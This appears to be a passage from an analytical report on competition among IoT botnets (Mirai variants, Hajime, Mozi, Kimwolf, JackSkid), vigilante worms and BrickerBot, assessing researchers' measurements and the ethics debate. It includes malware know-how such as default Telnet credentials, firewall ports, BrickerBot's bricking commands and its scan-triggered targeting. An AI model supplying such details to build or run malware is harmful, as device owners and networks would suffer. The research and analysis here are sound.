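This second quantity, R, is the effective reproduction number. When a botnet's size is steady, each infection replaces itself once, so R equals 1 whatever R₀ is. If R₀ is 4, the botnet grows until it holds 75% of the pool and then stays there, because only 25% is left to infect and 4 × 0.25 = 1.

Griffioen and Doerr estimated a reproduction number of 1.0033 when infections and cleanups were almost balanced, at 27,182 and 26,757 a day, so a value very close to 1 was inevitable. The difference between the two daily figures is also tiny beside the normal variation in each, which was more than 18,000 a day. Their estimate is of R, the effective reproduction number, rather than R₀, and mainly reflects a steady total number of infections.

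The distinction affects how many devices a cleanup must secure. In this simple model, defenders can end an infection by permanently securing a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the pool, which is about one device in 300 if R₀ really were 1.0033 and three-quarters of devices if it were 4.

Griffioen and Doerr's other results suggest that R₀ is well above 1.0033. If a device is infected for 12 hours and then free for 33, it is infected about 27% of the time, so R₀ is about 1.4. If it is free for only 1.5 hours, it is infected 89% of the time and R₀ is about 9. Neither is a proper estimate, because devices vary widely around these averages and some reinfections come from saved password lists rather than random scanning. But with either value, a cleanup would have to reach a large part of the pool.

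The claim that botnets depend on their operators has better support than the reproduction number. Mirai's loader installs the malware on each device. If the loader goes offline, the bots keep scanning but most variants cannot add devices, so the infection would disappear as devices rebooted. This dependence comes from Mirai's design and does not apply to botnets whose bots install the malware themselves.

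Griffioen and Doerr also found that large botnets tended to shrink, with a correlation of −0.16 between size and subsequent growth. They took this as a sign that botnets were slowly losing control of these devices. But any population that fluctuates around a steady level shows the same pattern, because an unusually high count is more likely to be followed by a fall than by a rise.

### Hajime and Mozi

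Four years later, *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) compared Hajime and Mozi from July 2022 to February 2023 and found almost no competition. Both botnets reuse Mirai's password-guessing code, and neither has a central control server. Their bots pass files and instructions directly to each other, so a researcher can map the network by imitating a bot and requesting the addresses other bots have stored. Böck and colleagues then contacted each bot they had found about once a minute.

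Hajime had about 14,300 bots on an average day and Mozi had about 17,100. On every day of the study, fewer than 1% of their addresses appeared in both. Over the eight months, 16,221 addresses had infections from both botnets within 24 hours of each other, and Böck and colleagues classed only 611 of these as possible takeovers.

| | Griffioen and Doerr | Böck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to March 2018 | July 2022 to February 2023 |
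| Malware compared | 39 Mirai variants | Hajime and Mozi |
| Method | Waited for bots to probe a telescope and honeypots | Contacted the bots directly |
| Takeovers | About 28,000 of 203,000 devices | 611 possible cases |
| Co-infection | 8.9% of devices | Ruled out by assumption |

The 611 cases average two or three a day. About 22,000 new bot identities appeared daily across the two botnets. Most were probably restarted devices, since both botnets give a bot a new identity when it restarts. Even if many takeovers went unnoticed, a restarted device very rarely moved to the other botnet.

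Böck and colleagues attribute this to the botnets' different ways of entering devices. Hajime had 10 methods and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four: guessing Telnet passwords, exploiting one flaw in Eir routers and exploiting two in Dasan routers. The flaws each botnet used had been public for years, so either operator could have copied the other's methods. The researchers speculate that the operators deliberately avoided each other to get devices to themselves.

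Other evidence suggests separate populations of devices. Böck and colleagues looked up two days of addresses in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of the 11,444 Hajime addresses with a result, 4,631 appeared to be MikroTik routers, and only Hajime used a flaw specific to those routers. The device evidence is weaker for Mozi because Shodan had results for only 14% of its addresses. More than 93% of Mozi's infections were in China, India, Russia and Greece, while Hajime's were spread much more evenly across 182 countries.

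### Could lockout hide the competition?

A low takeover rate can also mean that lockout works well. Suppose Hajime and Mozi can both enter the same router. Whichever gets there first closes the ports, which keeps the other out. An observer sees one botnet on the router month after month and no sign that a second one keeps trying.

Mozi also has the advantage of surviving a reboot on most devices, because it adds itself to their start-up files. Hajime has to infect a device again after a reboot, so each time one of its routers rebooted, Mozi had a chance to infect the router and stay on it. By 2022, Mozi had been spreading for more than two years. Before the study began, it might already have controlled most of the routers that both botnets could infect, leaving few that still switched between them.

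Böck and colleagues could also have missed some takeovers because of how they identified them. When an address showed Hajime, then Mozi, then Hajime again, they concluded that two devices were sharing it, because lockout should prevent both botnets from running on one device. But the same sequence would appear if Mozi took a device from Hajime and Hajime later retook it. Griffioen and Doerr had also found that lockout often fails, at least among Mirai variants.

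Böck and colleagues counted a possible takeover only if the second botnet appeared within six hours of the first. This limit may exclude many real takeovers, because in 2018 a device took 33 hours on average to be infected again. It also lets in false ones when a provider reassigns an IP address from one infected customer to another. They expected false takeovers to outnumber missed ones, but had no independent count to check this.

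A better test is to remove one botnet and see whether the other takes over its devices. Something close to this happened on 7 December 2022, when Mozi suddenly lost most of its bots in a Russian network where it had held up to 4,671. Hajime kept its roughly 20 bots there, so whatever happened affected only Mozi. Hajime did not take over the thousands of devices that Mozi lost. The network was never among Hajime's ten largest, so Hajime can't have had more than 264 bots there.

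This fits the idea that the two botnets needed different devices. It isn't conclusive, because Böck and colleagues suspect that the provider had patched or isolated the devices, and either measure might have kept Hajime out as well. Still, this evidence, the MikroTik routers and the differences in geography together make separate populations the more likely explanation for most of the gap. Lockout may explain some of the rest, particularly among devices with weak Telnet passwords.

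Böck and colleagues compared only two botnets, so their result does not show that competition had ended in general. Either botnet could have been losing devices to dozens of Mirai variants that the study did not track. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021, so nobody was adding new entry methods to either botnet during the study, including methods copied from the other.

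The Hajime and Mozi populations were nevertheless almost stable. Hajime lost about 12 bots a day on average and Mozi about one. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that such botnets die out without constant help from their operators. Mirai variants that rely on a loading server may well die out without that help, but Hajime and Mozi kept infecting devices by themselves.

### How shared and changing addresses distort the counts

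All these studies use internet addresses as a proxy for devices at some point, and the two don't match well. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), an assessment of a Dutch scheme for sharing information about infected machines, describes two opposite errors. Several devices behind one home router appear as a single address, so a count of addresses is too low. Providers also move customers between addresses, so one device can appear several times and the count is too high. This overcounting matters little within a day but grows over longer periods, and its size varies by country.

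Böck and colleagues recorded 881,616 Hajime addresses in eight months, about 60 times the number of bots on an average day. Part of that difference is real turnover among infected devices, but counting each address as a separate device would still greatly overstate how many were infected.

Comparing IP addresses can lead researchers to see takeovers that didn't happen or miss ones that did. If Hajime has infected a house's camera and Mozi its video recorder, both use the router's address, so they could look like two botnets fighting over one device. If the camera then reboots and Mozi infects it, but the provider has meanwhile given the house a new address, a researcher who compares addresses will miss the takeover.

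Griffioen and Doerr's method avoids some of these problems. The seed distinguishes two infections behind the same address, and it stays the same if a running bot moves to another address. But a reboot produces a new seed, so the address is the only link between one infection and the next. They assumed that owners had secured most of the devices they did not see infected again, but some of those devices may have come back at a different address.

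The 14% takeover rate could therefore be too high or too low. The contrast with Hajime and Mozi is more reliable than either number because it is so large. Errors in addresses could plausibly double or halve a count, but they are unlikely to make frequent competition look like almost none.

### Television boxes in 2025 and 2026

The largest botnets have since moved from cameras and routers to cheap Android television boxes. Many of these boxes contain residential proxy software, which lets strangers send web traffic through a household's connection. According to *The $30 Trojan horse* (Meyer, 2026), slides from the network company Nokia, RapperBot had 30,000 to 50,000 bots in early 2025, Aisuru had 300,000 to 500,000 by the middle of the year, and Kimwolf had about three million by the end of it.

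Kimwolf infected these boxes through a flaw in the proxy software, and other operators copied the method, much as the smaller Mirai botnets had copied passwords in 2018. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) counts more than 20 botnet families competing for these devices by June 2026. The median attack came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. Over the same year, however, the number of devices active in attacks each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million.

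Competition appears to have made each botnet smaller while the total number of infected devices grew. It was not enough to keep the total down, but it may have slowed the growth. That can't be determined without a similar pool of devices that had no rival botnets. The pool was also changing, as manufacturers kept selling boxes with proxy software already installed.

The size of an attack is also a poor measure of a botnet's size. Twenty botnets of 30,000 devices each would total 600,000, far fewer than eight million. Operators may be using only some of their bots in each attack, or a few botnets may be much larger than the rest. Nokia, which sells protection against these attacks, describes its figures as estimates for one moment in a fast-changing situation.

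JackSkid, one of the four botnets that the authorities moved against in March 2026, provides more direct evidence of rivalry. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) found that its installation scripts remove six competing botnets by name, as well as older versions of JackSkid. Later versions also watch for new competitors and stop them within milliseconds of launch. The developer evidently expected rivals on the same devices, though the code does not show how many devices passed from one botnet to another.

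These botnets may not all be rivals. Meyer concludes from shared encryption code, certificates and servers that Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid were a single operation using several sets of code. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast are more cautious about the connection. They also describe a parody news site, probably run by people associated with Kimwolf, that claimed to expose JackSkid's operator. If Meyer is right, some apparent takeovers may have been one group moving devices between its own botnets.

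Two operators can also use the same device without either wanting to remove the other. Nokia (2025) noted that compromised devices often begin as residential proxies and later take part in DDoS attacks. An attacker who got in through the proxy may leave the proxy running, especially if renting it out is profitable.

Measuring takeovers on television boxes will be harder than it was for Mirai. Most of the boxes are behind home routers and accept no connections from outside, so an internet-wide scan can't find them. Griffioen and Doerr's method depends on bots probing random addresses, but the version of JackSkid for these boxes has no scanner. Its operator reaches new boxes through the proxy networks, so a network telescope would receive no probes from infected boxes.

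## Hajime and earlier worms that claimed to protect their hosts

Self-spreading software that removes other malware is much older than internet-connected cameras. Den_Zuko, a virus for early IBM PCs, deleted a virus called Brain and took its place. Some programmers later wrote "anti-virus viruses" meant to be helpful, but users considered them as unwanted as any other virus, as Bontchev reported in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). A vigilante worm is a program of this kind that someone releases without permission, claiming that it protects the machines it enters.

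### Code Green, Welchia and Wifatch

Code Green was a response to Code Red, a worm that infected web servers in 2001. It was one of several colour-named worms that people proposed to counter Code Red, according to WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011). *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) lists Code Green as written but, unlike some other worms, not as released, so it may never have cleaned a stranger's server.

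Welchia, a worm that spread in 2003, entered Windows machines through a known flaw, removed another worm called Blaster and installed the patch for the flaw. It also opened a backdoor, a hidden way for its author to get back in. Weaver and Ellis think Welchia's author patched the machines to avoid infecting them twice and to get rid of a competitor that made them unstable.

Welchia caused more trouble on networks than Blaster, the worm it removed. Blaster scanned slowly, using ordinary connections. Welchia's faulty scanner sent test messages so fast that they clogged the local network, and the worm disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls Welchia the most famous attempt at a good worm.

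Linux.Wifatch is closer to Hajime, because it infected routers and cameras. A researcher noticed it on his own home router in November 2014, according to SecurityWeek (2015). It got in mostly by guessing weak Telnet passwords, then shut Telnet down and left a notice telling the owner to change the password and update the firmware. It also removed several well-known kinds of malware. It could set one type of Dahua recorder to reboot every week. Symantec (2015) suggests that Wifatch couldn't defend these recorders properly, so its developers used the reboots to clear out malware regularly.

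Symantec estimated that Wifatch had infected tens of thousands of devices and saw no attacks from them in several months of monitoring. The worm contained backdoors, but they accepted only commands digitally signed by its authors. In October 2015 the authors, who called themselves the White Team, published most of the source code. Softpedia's *Creators of the Benevolent Linux.Wifatch Malware Reveal Themselves* reports that they signed it with the worm's key to prove who they were, but withheld the control software and the passwords.

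### How Hajime works

On 5 October 2016, five days after Jha posted Mirai's source code, a honeypot set up to catch Mirai recorded a more sophisticated worm. Sam Edwards and Ioannis Profetis, who ran the honeypot at Rapidity Networks, could find no earlier description of it. Mirai is Japanese for "future", so they named the worm Hajime, which means "beginning".

In *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) reported that the worm contained a configuration file dated 26 September, before the release of Mirai's code. The worm's scanner resembled Qbot's. They concluded that Hajime probably contained no Mirai code, although Böck and colleagues later classed it as a descendant of Mirai. The date supports the earlier conclusion, at least for the worm's first version.

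A Hajime bot picks random addresses, connects to port 23 and, in the first version, tries 12 username and password pairs in order. Once logged in, it usually installs a tiny program that fetches a larger one. The larger program joins the network that BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, uses to find files. To find a Hajime file, the bot computes a search key from the day's date and the file's name, then looks up the key to get the addresses of other bots that have the file. The first file it fetches lists the current versions of the worm's components, and the bot then downloads any it lacks. Hajime's author can therefore update the whole botnet by giving new files to a few bots, and police have no control server to seize.

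The first version of Hajime was badly protected against other intruders. Its files had a field that appeared to be for a digital signature, but the program never checked it. A programming mistake also gave every bot the same encryption key. One type of message opened a command line on the device that received it, and that message had no signature field. Anyone who worked out the protocol could probably have taken control of an infected camera.

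Edwards and Profetis published these weaknesses, and Hajime's author fixed them. By April 2017, bots accepted only messages signed with the author's key. The author had also begun to sign as "Hajime Author", a name Edwards and Profetis had invented. Symantec complained that the researchers had in effect done the author's quality testing for free.

Once running, Hajime instructs the device's firewall to drop connections to four ports. Radware's *Hajime* (2017) explains the choice.

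| Port | Service | Likely reason for blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Telnet | Mirai's main way in |
| 7547 | Remote management by internet providers | A Mirai variant attacked it in November 2016 |
| 5555 | Alternative port for remote management | Exposes the same kind of service |
| 5358 | Communication between devices, or Telnet on some devices | Hajime itself used it to get in |

Hajime also deletes a set of firewall rules that some internet providers apparently use to keep remote management open for themselves, so they lose access to their customers' routers. A provider that distributed repairs through remote management could not have fixed an infected router until the router rebooted.

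### The author's stated purpose

About every ten minutes, Hajime displayed a signed message on the device's terminal that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who looks for security weaknesses in order to fix them. Few people ever open a terminal on a camera, so hardly any camera owners would have seen the message, and its readers were mostly security researchers. Wifatch's notice at least appeared to anyone who tried to log in by Telnet.

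The code partly supports the message. Symantec found no means of flooding targets and no attack code except the part that spreads the worm. But the author could still open a command line on any infected device and add new components. Edwards and Profetis at first thought the author would likely sell attacks eventually, though they allowed that Hajime might be a research project or a hobby. By mid-2018 researchers had still recorded no attack, which counts against their first guess but doesn't show that the author had ruled one out.

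Hajime also hid itself by deleting its program file and taking the name of an ordinary Telnet service. Later versions varied a telltale command, apparently to avoid honeypots. Even a protective worm has reason to hide, though hiding looks suspicious, because rival malware searches for known programs and shuts them down. The White Team gave a similar reason for not publishing Wifatch's code earlier.

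### Tracking Hajime by its keys

Hajime's design made it unusually easy to count, because researchers could calculate the same daily search keys as the bots and look up who was sharing Hajime's files. For *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), Herwig, Harvey and colleagues did this every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018. They also pretended to share the files themselves, so that bots looking for a copy would contact them.

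They then connected to each bot they found. Hajime bots identify themselves with a public key, a long number that each bot generates when its main program starts. Counting keys is more reliable than counting IP addresses, which can understate or overstate the number of bots. In China, each address had more than three bots behind it on average, while in Brazil each bot used more than one address.

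Until late March, Hajime had about 40,000 active bots at a time. On 24 March its author added Chimay-Red, an exploit for MikroTik routers that had become public in a leak of CIA hacking tools. The average rose from 42,674 bots in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next hour, and the botnet passed 93,000 a day later. On 8 May the author added an attack on a type of fibre router, and Hajime reached its maximum of 95,746 bots 31 hours later. By 31 May the average had fallen back to 42,042.

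Individual infections were short. Half of the keys disappeared within about five hours, and Böck and colleagues found almost the same median, 5.55 hours, in 2022 and 2023. Something besides reboots, perhaps crashes, must also have been ending infections. Earlier research had found that home routers reboot about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones, yet Hajime infections were shorter in the United States than in India and Brazil.

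The added exploits are hard to interpret, but they are consistent with a protective aim, because a worm can protect only the devices it can enter. Hajime began to exploit the flaws in the fibre routers ten days after the flaws became public, so other attackers could have exploited them too.

But Hajime does not seem to have blocked the new ports it used to get in. Herwig and colleagues list the same four blocked ports that Symantec had reported in 2017, although by 2018 Hajime was also getting in through others, including ports 80, 81 and 9000. A MikroTik router that it entered through port 80 apparently remained open to the next attacker with the same exploit. Hajime's author may have had an innocent reason, because blocking port 80 would lock owners out of the router's settings page. Even so, Hajime was taking over routers without protecting them from the attack it had just used, which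 is hard to reconcile with a purely protective aim.

The author made another ambiguous change on 26 March 2018. Herwig and colleagues report that an update let Hajime start again after a reboot on one type of processor, which accounted for about three-quarters of the bots, but Böck and colleagues write that Hajime cannot survive a reboot. Herwig and colleagues were collecting the updates as they came out, so their account is probably more reliable for 2018, though the author may have dropped the feature later. Surviving a reboot would have made the protection last longer, but it would also have made Hajime harder for an owner to remove.

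A week later the author sent out a new message, Archimedes' boast that he could move the world with a lever and a place to stand. It could be a joke about the size of the botnet, and it doesn't mention securing anyone's system.

### Did Hajime hold Mirai back?

Symantec described Hajime and the remains of Mirai as fighting a battle for insecure devices. The available evidence that Hajime was winning, and that this was why Mirai shrank, is indirect. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing how often Mirai infected similar devices with and without Hajime, or by finding a network where Hajime suddenly disappeared and checking whether Mirai came back.

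The mechanism is plausible. By spring 2017, Radware found Hajime using 61 of Mirai's factory passwords and two more, so both worms could enter many of the same cameras. While Hajime was running on a camera, Mirai couldn't log in through port 23. Hajime also accounted for nearly half of the bot activity in Radware's honeypots that March and April.

Herwig and colleagues compared Hajime and Mirai more directly on port 7547. The attack on this port hides a download command in the setting for a router's time server. A router without the flaw treats the command as a server name and tries to look it up. No such server exists, so the query goes to one of the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's naming system. The researchers had access to a fifth of the queries reaching one of these root servers. Between November 2016 and April 2018 they found 125 million such commands, of which 96.6% came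 from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai.

This doesn't show that Hajime kept Mirai out. The queries come from routers that resisted the attack, so they only show which malware was trying to get in. Mirai also had less to gain from port 7547 once Deutsche Telekom had patched its routers. Mirai began using this attack on 26 November 2016, and its infections peaked within days. Hajime's first attempts came a month later and were few until January, so they can hardly explain why Mirai lost the routers it had gained through that port.

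Vietnam's early figures fit the claim better. One Vietnamese provider's Mirai infections fell by 90.2% between September 2016 and February 2017, and honeypot studies in early 2017 placed Vietnam among the three countries with the most Hajime infections, so Hajime might have been taking Mirai's devices there. A year later, however, Vietnam had only 0.42% of Hajime's bots. If Hajime had displaced Mirai, it should have remained on the devices, whereas both worms would have lost them if the provider had secured or blocked them. The studies used different methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

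Hajime's size also limits how much of Mirai's decline it could have caused. Mirai lost roughly 100,000 to 200,000 devices between late 2016 and the end of February 2017. If Hajime had around 40,000 devices by then, as it did a year later, it was keeping Mirai off at most that many at any one time. Edwards and Profetis had estimated in October 2016 that Hajime had 130,000 to 185,000 devices, which would be enough to explain most or all of the decline. But they calculated this from the number of attacks on their honeypots by assuming that a device makes no more than two million attempts a day. If devices scanned five times faster, the estimate would fall to between 26,000 and 37,000. Symantec's "modest estimates" in April 2017 were in the tens of thousands.

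Whatever protection Hajime gave was also temporary, because the firewall rules were only in the device's memory and a reboot cleared them. Symantec compared the cycle of reboots and new infections to the film *Groundhog Day*.

Hajime had to reinfect devices repeatedly to keep them. Herwig and colleagues recorded 10.5 million keys in 126 days, or about 84,000 new keys a day, for a botnet that usually had between 40,000 and 90,000 bots. Some of these keys came from software updates, but most probably came from new infections. Reinfection requires constant scanning of other people's networks. If the worm stopped spreading, most of its protection would disappear within days.

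Hajime therefore probably kept Mirai off tens of thousands of devices at a time, often for only a few hours. The evidence doesn't support crediting Hajime with Mirai's decline, which the actions of network operators explain better.

### The dispute over benevolent worms

Computer scientists were arguing about helpful worms long before Hajime. Fred Cohen, who formally defined computer viruses in his early work, thought self-spreading programs could do useful maintenance. In 1994, Vesselin Bontchev, then a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, collected the objections to this idea and looked for ways to address them.

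The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to such worms mainly because they act without consent. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) writes that a worm appeals to people because "you use technology to force them to do what you want". Good software distribution lets people choose what to install, see where it is and remove it. These features all hinder a worm's spread, so in Schneier's view, making a worm spread better necessarily makes it a worse way to deliver software. Schneier was responding to a news report about Microsoft research. Several readers pointed out that the research was about distributing data efficiently, not breaking into computers, but his argument doesn't depend on that example.

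One reader, Dave C., replied, "What's so magical about consent?" He argued that nobody may start a fire and then stop the fire brigade from putting it out, and that a vulnerable server on a public network is a similar nuisance. He thought patching without permission was a fair compromise, because suing every owner would cost far too much and disconnecting them all would be too harsh. This is a good argument for allowing someone to intervene, but a weaker defence of Hajime, because a fire brigade is identifiable, has legal powers and has somebody to complain to. Weaver and Ellis add that anyone who creates such a worm commits a crime in most countries, whatever their intention, and that even a government's worm would break other countries' laws once it spread abroad.

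The White Team partly accepted the objection in answers that Symantec published. They agreed that ethical software should ask before acting and admitted that Wifatch didn't, but argued that the harm they prevented, such as stolen passwords and wasted electricity, outweighed their use of other people's devices.

Bontchev proposed a self-spreading program that would require the consent of a machine's administrator. The program would install itself only after the administrator had sent out a signed invitation and each side had verified the other's identity. WeLiveSecurity notes that antivirus updates now work in much the same way. But few owners of infected cameras would know to send an invitation, so Bontchev's condition would exclude most of the devices that Hajime entered.

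Weaver and Ellis point out that nobody can test a benevolent worm on all the machines it might reach. If its patch requires a restart, the worm could do more damage to a critical system than the infection it was meant to remove. Ryan, another of Schneier's readers, answered that a benevolent worm uses the same holes as a malicious one, so it enters only machines that would have become infected anyway. This is nearly true of Hajime's first hosts, since Mirai infected an unprotected camera in little more than an hour. But two worms that enter the same machine can affect it and the network around it very differently, as Welchia and Blaster did.

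A faulty worm is also hard to withdraw. Bontchev called it almost impossible for the author of a virus to find every copy and replace it with a corrected one. Hajime's signed updates partly solve this problem. Its bots look for a new configuration once a day, and Herwig and colleagues found that nearly all of them quickly switched to each new version of the main program. Many bots, however, kept using an old scanning component until the main program changed again.

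This answer works only while the author keeps sending updates. According to Böck and colleagues, Hajime has had none since 2018, yet it was still running in early 2023. Outsiders can't easily shut it down. Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to cut the bots off from one another and found none that would work well without harming BitTorrent's own network or blocking innocent users. Cohen had suggested that copies delete themselves when they were doing too little useful work. An expiry date would be simpler, but once the worm expired, the camera would be as exposed as it is after a reboot.

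Owners also have to trust someone they can't identify. A digital signature proves that the same person sent two messages, but it doesn't reveal who that person is or what they will do next. Radware warned that "whoever has the 'keys' of the botnet will decide its fate", and listed what a thief could do with Hajime's keys, from spying through cameras to destroying every infected device in a chosen city. The White Team's answer to whether owners should trust them was "Of course not, you should secure your device." They said that owners could trust their intentions, but that somebody might steal the key or find a bug that let anyone in.

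In Bontchev's proposal, a named company would sign the program, so a user who found something malicious in it could prove where it came from and hold the company responsible. An anonymous vigilante would have to reveal their identity to offer the same assurance, and would then risk arrest.

Brad Templeton, also replying to Schneier, proposed a worm that would only warn users and leave the patching to them. He accepted that this met the practical objections better than the objection of principle. Another reader pointed out that a program that doesn't infect the machine and spread from it isn't a worm. A warning is also harder to deliver on a camera or router, which usually has no screen to show it, than on a PC.

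Weaver and Ellis think benevolent worms are unnecessary. Anyone with authority over a machine can install patch management, which delivers updates only to enrolled machines. It doesn't have to search for targets, so it can be faster than any worm. This argument is convincing for a company's own computers, but much less so for a home camera that nobody manages and whose maker may have stopped issuing updates. Such cameras are the best case for a benevolent worm, but neither Hajime nor a patch-management system could supply the missing firmware.

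## BrickerBot and other malware that destroys devices

A camera with a fixed factory password and no firmware updates is hard to protect from outside. Hajime could block its ports, but only until the next reboot. BrickerBot's author chose to brick such devices so that no botnet could use them. Bricking a device means damaging its stored software so that it no longer works. The owner can sometimes undo the damage by reinstalling the firmware, but many cameras offer no practical way to do that.

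### What the honeypots recorded

*“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (Radware, 2017) describes two similar bots that began attacking a Radware honeypot within an hour of each other on the evening of 20 March 2017. BrickerBot.1 made 1,895 attempts in about four days and then stopped. BrickerBot.2 had made just over 333 attempts when Radware published the report, and was still active. Its connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts, so Radware could not trace them.

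BrickerBot broke into devices the way Mirai did, by guessing factory passwords over Telnet. BrickerBot.1 always started with the username "root" and the password "vizxv", which is also on Mirai's list. After logging in, the bot overwrote the device's storage, cut its internet connection, deleted its files and changed settings so that anything left would barely run. It did not install a program, so Radware had no malware file to analyze and could study only the commands the honeypot had received.

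The honeypot gave plausible replies to these instructions without carrying them out. To find out what they did to real hardware, a Radware employee volunteered his own outdoor camera, a model that Mirai could infect. Radware's *BrickerBot* reports that the camera dropped off the network and that neither a reboot nor the factory reset button revived it. This is good evidence that BrickerBot could destroy a device, but the test covered only one model, and other devices store their software differently.

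ICS-CERT, a US government team responsible for industrial control systems, issued an alert about BrickerBot on 12 April. *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017) advises owners to change factory passwords and turn off Telnet. Its technical details came from Radware and press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation of them. ICS-CERT had no information of its own about how many devices were carrying out the attacks.

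A different Radware honeypot then recorded a new version of BrickerBot. Radware's *BrickerBot.3* reports 1,118 attack attempts in 12 hours from at most 15 devices, and dates them to 21 April. A later Radware post gives 10 April for what seems to be the same wave.

### How BrickerBot found its targets

Most of the attacking devices made exactly 90 attempts and then disappeared. Radware worked out why by connecting to port 23 on one of them. Within seconds, that device made 90 attempts against the honeypot on Radware's own connection. Connecting to certain other ports also triggered the attempts.

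Radware's *BrickerBot only attacks compromised devices* concludes from this that the bots waited for infected devices to scan them and then attacked those devices. ZHtrap later used the same kind of trap to find devices it could take from other botnets. The method is quiet because the bots don't have to search the internet, and each one can work without a control server. BrickerBot could also destroy cameras and other devices that Hajime, another vigilante's program, was supposed to be protecting, because Hajime scans for new hosts much as Mirai does.

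Owners had some reason to fear BrickerBot even if their devices were free of such malware, although Radware told them otherwise. BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, later published part of the code in scrambled form. The programmer nyoshimizu unscrambled it and found that it also loads lists of targets, apparently prepared by a separate scanning program.

Janit0r's account also contradicts Radware's assurance. *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), Janit0r's retirement statement dated 10 December, describes a campaign in September 2017 against recorders and cameras, mainly from Hikvision and Dahua. According to the statement, Janit0r had found a way to take over most of the vulnerable Hikvision versions before criminals discovered it, and BrickerBot then disabled over a million devices in three weeks. If this is true, many of the Hikvision devices were not infected when BrickerBot attacked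 them.

### The claim of ten million devices

Janit0r's total was about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and over two million by late April, according to Silicon UK, and over 10 million by December. Radware could not verify the April figure.

Honeypots are a poor way to check such a total. A real camera stops responding once BrickerBot has destroyed it, but a honeypot keeps running, so the same device can attack it repeatedly. If each attacking device made 90 attempts, the 1,895 attempts in March would have come from about 21 devices attacking a single honeypot, and none of those attempts would have destroyed a real camera. A recorded attempt also doesn't show whether the same instructions would have worked on a real device.

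Researchers can sometimes estimate a botnet's size from the traffic reaching a few addresses, if the malware picks its targets at random. BrickerBot did not, at least when it was retaliating against scans. It would not have found a honeypot that only waited to be contacted, unless something else on the same internet connection was scanning. Janit0r also wanted to avoid honeypots.

LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis*, written a week after Janit0r's retirement, examines the released code and calls the 10 million figure an exaggeration. The code has separate instructions for dozens of product types, but BrickerBot could not brick many of them, so it restored their factory settings, restarted them, shut them down or changed a setting to force them offline. It probably attacked these devices again once their owners got them working. The 10 million may therefore count successful attacks,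 with many devices included several times.

LevelBlue also found Janit0r's message on a few thousand devices through Shodan. That is a poor estimate of the number destroyed, because a dead device can't display a message. But the rate of attacks supports LevelBlue's suspicion that some devices were counted more than once. An increase from two million in late April to 10 million in December would require about 34,000 attacks a day. All the Mirai variants that Griffioen and Doerr tracked in early 2018 together made about 27,000 infections a day, mostly by reinfecting the same devices. So 34,000 successful attacks a day is believable, but it is much less believable that each one hit a new device for more than seven months.

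Janit0r also claimed that BrickerBot tried to secure each device before destroying it, and called bricking "plan B" for devices that it probably couldn't secure. There is little evidence for this. Some of the released instructions replace a device's login with a random password, which would lock out botnets but also the owner. BrickerBot also probed 22 ports on a target, which could have been part of an attempt to secure it or just a search for a way in. Janit0r never published the code that worked over SSH, which may have done more to secure devices.

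### Outages at internet providers

In April 2017, thousands of customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their internet connections. According to the company's account in Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack*, attackers had got into one model of Zyxel modem through an open port and reset it to factory settings, so it could no longer log on to the network. Staff reinstalled the modems' software and blocked the way in. Sierra Tel also used up its stock of 1,500 modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could at first promise only 100.

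The repairs took nearly two weeks, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*. Janit0r said BrickerBot had been active on the network, but other malware had also just infected the modems. The outage is well documented, but the evidence for BrickerBot's part in it is mostly Janit0r's own account.

The same problem arises with an outage in India that July, which affected two state-owned providers, BSNL and MTNL. Janit0r publicly claimed responsibility, fearing that people would otherwise blame China. Estimates of the damage differ enormously:

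| Source | Modems or customers affected |
|---|---|
| BSNL, on 27 July | Nearly 2,000 BSNL modems |
| Bose | About 60,000 BSNL modems and 10,000 MTNL customers |
| Janit0r | A few hundred thousand BSNL and MTNL modems |

BSNL's figure comes from Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017). BSNL gave this figure two days before the outages ended and had a reason to play the problem down, while Janit0r had a reason to exaggerate it. Bose's estimate in *Was It "BrickerBot"?* falls between the two and is probably the safest to use, although it may include modems attacked by other malware. Some of the modems sent users to advertising and pornographic sites, which would make little sense for a program meant to take modems offline.

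Many of the Indian modems recovered after a reset and some reconfiguration, but Bose reports that quite a few were infected again once they reconnected. Loeb (2017) also warns that reset modems remained open to attack. A factory reset restores the factory password, so unless someone changes it, the modem is as easy to enter as before. The attacks caused serious disruption in India and at Sierra Tel, but they didn't permanently remove most of these modems from the host pool.

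### Janit0r's argument

Janit0r claimed to have begun cleaning up providers' networks in 2015 without destroying anything. Janit0r decided to sabotage devices after attackers began exploiting the remote management flaw behind the Deutsche Telekom outage of November 2016. Janit0r had expected that year's huge attacks to force the industry to act, but concluded after a few months that conventional measures were too slow.

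In *Internet Chemotherapy*, Janit0r blames internet providers most. They could have solved nearly all of the problem by blocking outside access to the ports used to manage customers' equipment, yet some still hadn't done so after BrickerBot had been sabotaging that equipment for months. Manufacturers had little financial reason to improve security. Attacks were growing, and a worse criminal might have used the same devices to disrupt much of the internet. Janit0r argues that destroying devices would give governments and companies time to fix the problem, and compares this to chemotherapy, a harsh treatment for a seriously ill patient.

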